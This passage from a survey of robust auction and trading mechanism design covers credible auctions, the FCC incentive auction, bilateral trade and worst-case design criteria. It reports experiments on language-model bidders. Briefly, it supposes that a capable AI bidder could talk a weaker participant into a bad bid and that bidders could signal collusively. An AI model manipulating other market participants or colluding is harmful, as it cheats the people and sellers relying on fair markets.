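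The result doesn't cover members who pay one another. In M and N's ring, N could quit at once and let M win at 4 instead of 8. N gains nothing by quitting, so the theorem holds, but M can share the saving with N afterwards. Li says the model leaves out such payments, as well as acts like throwing a brick through another participant's window.

### What the operator has to promise

A sealed second-price auction requires bidders to trust that the price is the second-highest bid. Each bidder sees only its own bid, the result and the price, so the only promise it can check is that it won't pay more than it bid. If it could rely only on that promise, it would do better to bid less than its value for the item.

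In the clock auction, the operator can promise each bidder that the price will never fall, that quitting is free, and that the last bidder pays the price shown. A bidder can check all of this from its own screen. Staying until 10 is then best even if the operator has invented every rival. Li proved that a rule has an obviously strategy-proof version if and only if an operator can carry it out using only promises that each participant can check alone.

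These promises protect the bidder's strategy but not its profit, so an operator who invents rivals can still push the price up from 4 to 9. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) examines whether she would want to. It assumes that the operator talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone, and is willing to cheat as long as what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if she still has nothing to gain by cheating.

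The sealed second-price auction is not credible. If the highest bid is 100 and the next is 60, the operator can charge the winner 99, and the winner can't tell that nobody bid 99. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

The ascending auction is credible if it has the right minimum price. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and the second-last bidder quits at 60. If the operator stops there, she gets 60. If she pretends that a rival is still bidding and raises the price to 61, the last bidder has a one in 40 chance of quitting, which would leave her with no sale. Her average revenue therefore drops to about 59.5. Below 50, a fake bid would be worth the risk, so she sets a publicly announced minimum price of 50 and has no reason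 to fake bids above it. In the sealed auction, she can fake a bid without this risk because she has already seen the winner's limit.

Akbarpour and Li's trilemma is that an auction can't have all three of the properties in this table.

| Format | One sealed round | Honest bidding is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending, with the right minimum price | no | yes | yes |

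The trilemma applies to single-item auctions that maximize the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution. Akbarpour and Li don't rank the trilemma's three properties. An online advertising auction has to finish in milliseconds, which is too fast for a clock auction.

The result also depends on what the operator knows. If she can tell from a bidder's past purchases that it will pay at least 90, she can invent rival bids up to 90 without risk. A bidder that saves time by giving its limit to the auction site's own software turns the clock auction back into a sealed one. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) finds that even the best first-price auction stops being credible when only the seller knows her cost, although an open ascending auction can still be credible. Akbarpour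 and Li also assume that each bidder sees correctly what it won and paid, which rules out an operator who sells counterfeit copies to several winners.

### Locking the bids in advance

Cryptographic commitments, which fix a bid without revealing it, offer a way around the trilemma. In the first round, every bidder sends a commitment, and the operator passes copies to everyone. In the second round, the bidders reveal their bids. The operator can no longer invent a bid of 99 after seeing the bid of 100.

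The operator could still submit boxes with bids of 70, 80, 90 and 99 and open only the most profitable one, so the scheme also needs a penalty for unopened boxes. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg proved that such an auction can make honest bidding the best strategy, maximise revenue and leave the operator no profitable way to cheat unless she breaks standard cryptography. It isn't credible by Akbarpour and Li's definition, because they set no limit on the operator's computing power. Later work, such as *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), replaces private messages with public announcements.

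Each of these repairs adds software, which may have faults like those Fonseca and colleagues found in formally verified systems. A clock auction with a minimum price needs much less code.

### Older language models and the clock

Zhu and colleagues tested whether formats that help people also help language models. In their auctions, three models had independent values between $0 and $49 and either submitted sealed second-price bids or decided whether to stay in as the price on a clock rose 50 cents at a time. In their matching markets, four models acted as students competing for four schools. The students either submitted full rankings under deferred acceptance or answered questions such as whether a given school was their favourite among those left. The schools' priorities had a special structure that makes the question-and-answer version obviously strategy-proof. The researchers ran each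 matching format 50 times.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock | Pairs of schools in the wrong order, full ranking | Errors, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 3% | 0% |

The models underbid in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to overbid. Some of the models' bids were $10 to $20 away from their values, and the clock auction eliminated errors of that size. The perfect scores in matching are less impressive because the prompt listed the student's preferences in order. The model only had to pick the first school still available, and it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

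Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed formats and changed the prompts. They based the changes on *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), also by Li, which distinguishes reasoning about hypothetical cases, planning one's own later moves, and forming beliefs about others. Spelling out what happens after a win and after a loss cut the average underbid from $2.67 to $1.13. Asking the models to consider what their rivals expected of them raised the underbid to $3.47 and the error rate in matching from 4.2 to 9.1 per cent. The models seem to have erred partly because they strategised when they did not need to.

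Adding a short explanation of why honesty is safe reduced the average underbid to $1.53. One such explanation is that a bid determines whether you win but not what you pay. A similar explanation cut matching errors to 0.2 per cent. The paper concludes that one added sentence recovers nearly all the benefit of the simpler format, but this is true only of matching, since in the auctions it recovered about half.

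The models were old when the paper came out in May 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose them because stronger reasoning models might not have shown the weaknesses they wanted to study. They expect frontier models to master such auctions before long. The newer models that Hoshino and colleagues tested were already nearly always truthful under deferred acceptance.

### If participants never err

Li accepts that obvious strategy-proofness is "too demanding" when the participants are expert strategists and a trusted outsider audits the mechanism thoroughly. Capable AI systems may be expert strategists, which would remove the argument that simple formats prevent mistakes, but their skill doesn't supply the trusted audit. If an operator secretly invents a bid of 99, a perfect bidder loses as much as a confused one, so there is still a reason to use formats that are easy to check.

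Simple formats still help weaker participants in a mixed market, because a bidder in a clock auction doesn't have to trust anyone's explanation of why honest bidding is best. In a sealed second-price auction, a superhuman rival gains nothing by outplanning a novice, but it could talk the novice into a bad bid. The prompt experiments show how easily a few words can change a model's bid. The operator's description may also mislead bidders. Li cites research by Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, which found that Google's advertising material seemed to imply that its ad auction was strategy-proof, although it wasn't.

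Offering fewer moves removes ways to attack, but only those that go through the mechanism. A bidder in a clock auction can only stay or quit, so it can't write a market number into its bid. But it makes that choice many times. A clock that rises to $50 in 50-cent steps has 100 steps, and each one gives participants a chance to signal by quitting at an agreed price, or to knock a rival offline so that it misses its turn. A sealed auction has only one deadline to defend, so a clock auction can be harder to secure even though it is easier to reason about.

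### The auction that bought television stations

The US broadcast incentive auction, which closed in March 2017, shows how an obviously strategy-proof format can fail even when every participant uses its real name and makes no side deal. To shift radio spectrum from television to mobile internet, the FCC bought out television stations in one auction, sold the spectrum to wireless carriers in another, and moved the remaining stations onto fewer channels. The carriers paid $19.6 billion and the stations received $10.1 billion.

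The FCC used a descending clock auction to buy the stations. It offered each one a high price to go off the air, then lowered the offers. A station could quit at any time and keep broadcasting. Once the remaining channels had no room for a station, the FCC bought it at the current offer. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal showed that an owner with only one station should stay in until the offer falls below what the station is worth to them. That owner didn't need to understand or check the FCC's complicated calculation of which stations would fit.

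In *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) point out that this depends on each owner having only one station, but many owners had several. Suppose a town has four stations, worth 10, 20, 30 and 50 to their owners, and room for only two after the auction. If every owner bids honestly, the station worth 50 drops out first, then the one worth 30, and the FCC buys the other two for 30 each.

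Suppose one company owns the stations worth 10 and 20. If it bids honestly, it gains 20 on the first and 10 on the second, for a total of 30. If it instead withdraws the station worth 20 at the start, only one place is left. The station worth 50 takes it, and the FCC pays 50 for each of the other two. The company gains 40 on the one station it sells. The FCC's bill rises from 60 to 100, and the town loses a station worth 30 instead of one worth 20.

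This works only if the most valuable station is worth more than 40, so the company has to forecast its rivals' values. Better forecasting therefore helps the company again, even though no single station can gain from it. Checking ownership doesn't prevent this, because the company doesn't need to hide which stations it owns.

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what every eligible station was worth and simulated the auction. In the simulations, strategic withholding raised payments to stations by 13.5 per cent for the amount of spectrum the FCC finally bought, and by 42.4 per cent for the larger amount it first sought. Withholding relatively few stations was enough to produce these increases, and owners of single stations also gained.

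These figures come from a simplified model, not from observed bids, and the simulated payments were well below the real ones. Doraszelski and colleagues think their simplifications make the effect look smaller than it was. They also report that private equity firms that had bought stations before the auction sold 40 per cent of them in it, usually at a large profit, and resold another 54 per cent soon afterwards at a loss. This is consistent with firms buying some stations only to hold them back, but they may simply have misjudged what their stations would fetch.

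One proposed rule would stop an owner from withdrawing only the stations whose known characteristics suggested they were unlikely to earn much. In the simulations, this removed between 71 and 89 per cent of the increase. But the designer has to know who owns what, and the rule makes the format more complicated for the owners it restrains.

### Who can see the bids

Openness makes an operator easier to check, but it also helps cartel members check one another. Suppose a ring in a first-price auction agrees that one member, M, will win at just over 4, but another member, N, secretly bids 5 and wins. If the seller publishes the winner's name, M knows whom to punish in later sales. If she publishes only the price, M can't be sure whether a ring member or an outsider won. Akbarpour and Li note that art and wine auctions usually announce the price and keep the winner's name secret, and that one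 justification for the secrecy is that it tempts ring members to cheat. Secrecy is less useful when everyone can see afterwards who owns the goods, as with a phone licence.

Bidders can also use published bids to send messages, as US West did with the final digits of its bids. In tests by Erdogan and colleagues, most AI traders reached fewer good deals once they knew one another's exact values. But hiding everything protects a dishonest operator. Even if the operator announces the price, that alone doesn't expose a fake bid, because each loser can believe that another loser made it.

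A seller with time to run a clock auction can avoid much of this conflict. In Akbarpour and Li's model, the ascending auction is credible even though each bidder talks only to the operator, so the seller doesn't need to show bidders who else is taking part or when anyone quits. Zhu and colleagues ran their clock this way. Honest bidding is still obviously best, and a ring can't watch its members during the sale. But M would still notice if N broke their deal, because the price would rise past 4.

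## What caution costs in efficiency

A designer who guards against more cases can never guarantee more than before, and usually has to guarantee less. Let V(M, s) be the result of mechanism M in case s. The best guarantee she can get over a set S of cases is

G(S) = sup over M of inf over s in S of V(M, s).

Let S′ be a larger set that contains every case in S. Whatever mechanism she picks, its worst result over S′ is no better than its worst result over S. This holds for every mechanism, so the best worst-case result she can get over S′ is no better than the best she can get over S, which means G(S′) ≤ G(S).

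A seller who knows that a buyer's value is between 4 and 10 can guarantee herself 4 by charging 4. If the value might be as low as 1, she can guarantee only 1. If instead the value is between 4 and 20, she can still guarantee 4, so allowing for more possibilities does not always lower the guarantee. Chung and Ely's seller could likewise allow for every belief the buyers might hold without lowering her guarantee.

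The same argument applies to incentives. If the designer wants honesty to be the best strategy under a wider range of beliefs, fewer mechanisms qualify, and the best of them can't be better than the best of the original set.

### One buyer and one seller

The standard example has one item, worth c to its owner and v to a possible buyer. Each trader knows only its own value, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The item should change hands whenever v is above c. This happens half the time, and the gap between v and c then averages 1/3, so full efficiency yields an average gain of 1/6.

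Suppose a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c are private and drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can ensure trade whenever v exceeds c if both traders are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The best mechanism lets them trade only when v exceeds c by at least a quarter.

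A simple game achieves this. The buyer makes an offer and the seller names an asking price at the same time, and if the offer is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the offer is 0.62 and the asking price is 0.45, so they trade at about 0.53. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the offer is 0.48 and the asking price is 0.52, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2.

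The designer could instead fix a price of one half in advance and let the traders take it or leave it.

| Rule | The item changes hands when | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | v is above c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule for traders with correct beliefs | v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |

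Private information alone costs 16 per cent of the maximum, and guarding against wrong beliefs costs another 9.

### Why unknown beliefs lead to a posted price

If a designer wants honest reports whatever the traders believe, the rules must work for a buyer who is certain that c is 0.3 and for one who is certain that it is 0.7. Honesty must then be each trader's best reply to every value the other might have, which makes it a dominant strategy. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) proved in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only rules with this property under which nobody ever loses by taking part and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

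For rules that don't use chance, the proof is short.

1. Hold the seller's report fixed. If the price depended on the buyer's report, the buyer would choose whichever report led to the cheapest trade. So among trades with the same seller's report, the price must be the same.
2. By the same reasoning, the price must be the same among trades with the same buyer's report.
3. If a buyer with value v trades with some seller, a buyer with a higher value must trade with that seller too. Otherwise it would gain by claiming to have value v.

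Take any two pairs that trade, (v, c) and (v′, c′), and let v* be the higher of the two buyers' values. By step 3, a buyer with value v* trades with both sellers, and by step 2 it pays both the same price. By step 1, the original two pairs also trade at that price. Every trade therefore takes place at one price, which the designer has to set before receiving any reports.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) reaches the same conclusion by modeling traders with limited reasoning. Level-1 traders assume the other side moves at random, level-2 traders respond to level-1 traders, and so on. If the designer can't observe a trader's level and wants honesty to be the best strategy at every level, only posted prices work. A designer faces this problem when a market mixes people with AI systems whose depth of reasoning is unknown.

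### What the designer still has to know

A posted price makes the traders' beliefs irrelevant, but the designer needs some idea of their values to choose it. A price of one half produces no trade if both values are below a tenth. In *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Kang and Vondrák (2019) proved that when both values come from the same distribution, the best price is its average, which secures at least half of the maximum gain. They suggest that this helps to explain dark pools, private trading venues that take their prices from public exchanges and handle about 15 per cent of trading in American shares. Borrowing a price brings back an omitted channel, because a trader may be able to move that price on the exchange it comes from, as Eisenberg did with MNGO.

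*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows that if the designer knows nothing about the traders' values, no rule based on honest reports guarantees any fraction of the gains from trade. She can do better by letting the traders use their own knowledge. A coin toss picks one of them to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that trader can expect at least as much as it would get under the best rule tailored to the distributions. Since each trader has an even chance of being picked, together they average at least half of what the best tailored rule would give them, whatever the distributions, provided that the values are independent.

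In the uniform example, the coin toss yields 1/8, the same as the posted price. But the offer depends on a forecast, so forecasting skill matters again. A seller that knew the buyer's value v exactly would ask for just under v and take almost the whole gain. Every worthwhile trade would go through when that seller made the offer, so the total gain would rise. The guarantee covers only the total gain, not how the traders split it.

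A gentler change is the price cap in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), which lets the seller charge less than the posted price but not more. If a seller with a cost of 0.1 learns that the buyer's value is 0.4, she can lower her price to just under 0.4 and make a sale that a fixed price of 0.5 would have prevented.

Caution sacrifices a much smaller share of the gains from trade in large markets. A rule that Preston McAfee proposed in 1992 ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up, pairs them off, and drops the least valuable pair that could profitably trade. The remaining buyers pay the dropped buyer's value, and the remaining sellers receive the dropped seller's cost. With 20 worthwhile trades, the rule secures at least 95 per cent of the possible gain without any knowledge of the distributions. Hartline gives a similar result for auction revenue.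 With ten independent bidders whose values come from the same well-behaved distribution, a plain second-price auction earns at least 90 per cent of what the best tailored auction would. That guarantee is weaker if some of the ten collude or are one bidder using several names.

### How tailored rules fail

The average gain of 9/64 in the trading example depends on each trader having correct beliefs about the other, and about the other's beliefs, and on both playing the right equilibrium. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, notes that the same game has other equilibria, with average gains anywhere from zero to 9/64. In one, the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price.

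Level-1 traders do worse than equilibrium traders. A level-1 buyer offers 2v/3 and a level-1 seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/3, so they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. Their average gain is 1/12, which is half the maximum and well below the gain from a posted price. Crawford finds that level-2 traders shade their offers less than in equilibrium and gain more than the equilibrium average of 9/64. The gains from trade therefore depend on how deeply the traders reason, which the designer can't observe.

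The tailored rule also does not protect a trader from a better forecaster. When v is 0.8 and c is 0.2, the equilibrium price is 0.5. A buyer that could predict the seller's asking price of 0.38 would offer exactly that. Averaged over all values, such predictions raise the buyer's gain by nearly half and cut the seller's by more than a fifth, whereas under the posted price they would not help the buyer.

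The extreme case is the side bets of Crémer and McLean, which can take the bidders' entire surplus when their values are correlated. For example, two bidders each value an item at 10 or 4 with equal probability, and their values match 60 per cent of the time. A second-price auction raises 5.8 on average, while the higher of the two values averages 8.2. The seller can collect the whole 8.2 by adding two terms to the auction.

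- A bidder who reports 10 pays a fee of 2.4, which is exactly what it expects to gain from the auction.
- A bidder who reports 4 receives 2.4 if the other also reports 4, and pays 3.6 if the other reports 10.

An honest low bidder breaks even on the bet, while a high bidder who pretends to be low loses an average of 1.2 on it. That loss cancels the high bidder's gain from sometimes winning at a price of 4. Bidders therefore can't do better by lying, and they make no profit.

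The bets have to grow as the correlation weakens. If the values match only 51 per cent of the time, a low bidder must stand to win 36 or lose about 37.5, even though the item is worth at most 10.

A seller who estimates the chance of a match correctly on average can still lose money. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent in some sales and 70 per cent in others, with an average of 60 per cent. A low bidder that can tell the two kinds of sale apart stays out of the first, where it would lose 0.6 on the bet, and gains 0.6 in the second. Zhang (2021), in *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors*, notes that the best auction of this type varies widely with the assumed correlation, and that economists know relatively little about how such auctions perform when the assumption is wrong.

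### What the worst case leaves out

The maxmin criterion picks the mechanism with the best worst result, and economists have two main complaints about it.

The worst-case criterion ignores how likely each case is. If a buyer's value could be anywhere from 1 to 100, a seller who follows the criterion charges 1, even if she has good evidence that most buyers would pay 90. Hartline compares it with two other criteria, one based on the share of the best possible revenue that she earns and the other on regret, the amount by which she falls short of that revenue.

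| What the seller protects | Price | Lowest average revenue | Lowest share of the best possible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revenue | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| share of the best possible revenue | random, from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 18% | 82 |
| regret | random, from 37 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 37 |

None of the three criteria uses probabilities, but the last two give weight to cases where the seller has a lot to gain. Zhang uses regret because maxmin gives a seller no reason to sell when every bidder might value the goods at nothing. Under the regret criterion, she should sell each good in its own second-price auction with a random minimum price.

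The other complaint, which Tilman Börgers made in 2017, is that maxmin can approve a rule that sometimes does worse than another and never does better. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) models a seller who can make a product of any quality q at a cost of q²/2. Some buyers value it at q and others at 2q. If she sells only a standard version with q = 1 at a price of 1, she makes 0.5 from either kind of buyer. If she adds a premium version with q = 2 at a price of 3, she still makes 0.5 from the first kind but makes 1 from the second. The worst result is 0.5 under both plans, so maxmin treats them as equally good.

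Kambhampati solves this by giving the designer an ordered list of beliefs. The first covers only the worst cases, and she uses each later one only to break ties left by those before it. In the strictest version, she makes the worst result as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on. This picks out the plan with the premium version. In an auction, it always gives the item to the highest bidder, and its payments approach those of the second-price auction as the possible values get closer together.

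The method does badly with public goods. Ten residents each value a park at 1 or 0, and a profit-seeking firm can build it for 5. If eight residents want the park, it is worth 8 and the firm should build it, but under the mechanism that Kambhampati's formula selects, the firm builds it only 22 per cent of the time. If six want it, the firm builds it 2 per cent of the time. The firm can only charge residents whose reports affect the decision, so to earn anything it has to make the decision uncertain.

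The refinement answers Börgers's objection but mostly doesn't address the complaint about likelihood. A case that occurs 99 per cent of the time still matters only when the mechanisms being compared tie in every worse case. Kambhampati shows that using the method is equivalent to believing that worse cases are overwhelmingly more likely, but a seller with good data may know that they aren't.

### A less cautious rule with monitoring and revision

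A designer can use a tailored rule, watch for abuse, punish it and revise the rule when it stops working, rather than giving up efficiency in every sale to guard against the worst case. The FCC did something similar when it replaced free-form bids with preset bid increments.

Let g be what the tailored rule gains per sale over the worst-case rule while it works, and h what it loses per sale once participants have learned to exploit it. If it works for N sales and the designer then needs D sales to notice and revise it, the tailored rule comes out ahead only if

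g × N > h × D.

In the trading example, g is 1/64. If the traders start bidding like level-1 traders, h is 1/8 − 1/12 = 1/24, which is 8/3 times as large. A designer who takes 30 days to revise the rule therefore needs it to work for more than 80 days between failures. If trade stops altogether, she needs more than 240 days.

Participants that adapt faster reduce N, but the designer's committee still takes 30 days to fix a flaw. Arbitrum sells its fast lane every minute, so a flaw in that auction would affect 43,200 sales before a committee fixed it.

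She can reduce D by having software switch to the posted price. When the tailored rule is working, about 28 in every 100 pairs trade, compared with 12 or 13 if everyone is a level-1 trader. A program could check each block of 100 pairs and switch if fewer than 20 had traded. It would nearly always detect the drop in trading, and would raise a false alarm in about 3 blocks in 100. The rule would then need to work for only 267 pairs between failures.

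But participants can also adapt to the alarm. If traders shade their offers but still complete 20 deals in every 100, the alarm never sounds, and the average gain is about 0.116, less than the posted price's 0.125. Raising the threshold to 23 would roughly close this gap, but it would cause a false alarm in about one block in ten. A trader who prefers the posted price could also shade its offers to trigger the switch.

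Penalties don't help much here. A low offer from a buyer with a high value looks the same as an honest offer from a buyer with a low value, so the designer can't fine underbidding without sometimes fining honest buyers. Penalties work better against abuse the designer can observe, such as defaulting on a bid, and against participants who have something to lose.

Monitoring and revision therefore suit frequent, small sales in which abuse shows up in the records and the designer can change the rule as fast as participants find ways around it. They help little in a one-off sale, such as Turkey's sale of two telecoms licences, because the designer has no later sale to recover the loss in. The worst-case rule is safer there, although the designer still has to watch for moves outside the model.

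### The cost of each protection

| What the designer guards against | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs or unknown depth of reasoning | posted price | average gain falls from 84% to 75% of the maximum in the uniform example |
| Actions she doesn't know about | paying a fixed share of output | a profit of 60 instead of 80 if there turn out to be none |
| Extra identities | a false-name-proof auction | it can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the possible value with m goods |
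| Bidding rings | a fixed price with a knockout auction | about an eighth of revenue with ten honest bidders |
| Deals between a blockchain operator and a user | a fee rule that rules out every such deal | no useful rule also makes honesty dominant when space is limited |
| Races for speed | a batch auction every tenth of a second | an average delay of a twentieth of a second |
| Leaks from one round to the next | differential privacy | about 2% of revenue in one sale to 1,000 buyers, and far more over many rounds |
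| A cheating operator | a clock auction with the right minimum price | many steps instead of one sealed round |
| Faulty software | an hourly limit on withdrawals | honest users wait hours for large sums |

One protection can cover several rows, so the total cost can be less than the sum of the rows. When a seller has enough copies for everyone, a posted price makes buyers' beliefs irrelevant and leaves them no reason to bribe one another. If copies run short and a lottery decides who gets one, buyers can improve their odds by entering under extra names, so the seller also has to pay for identity checks.
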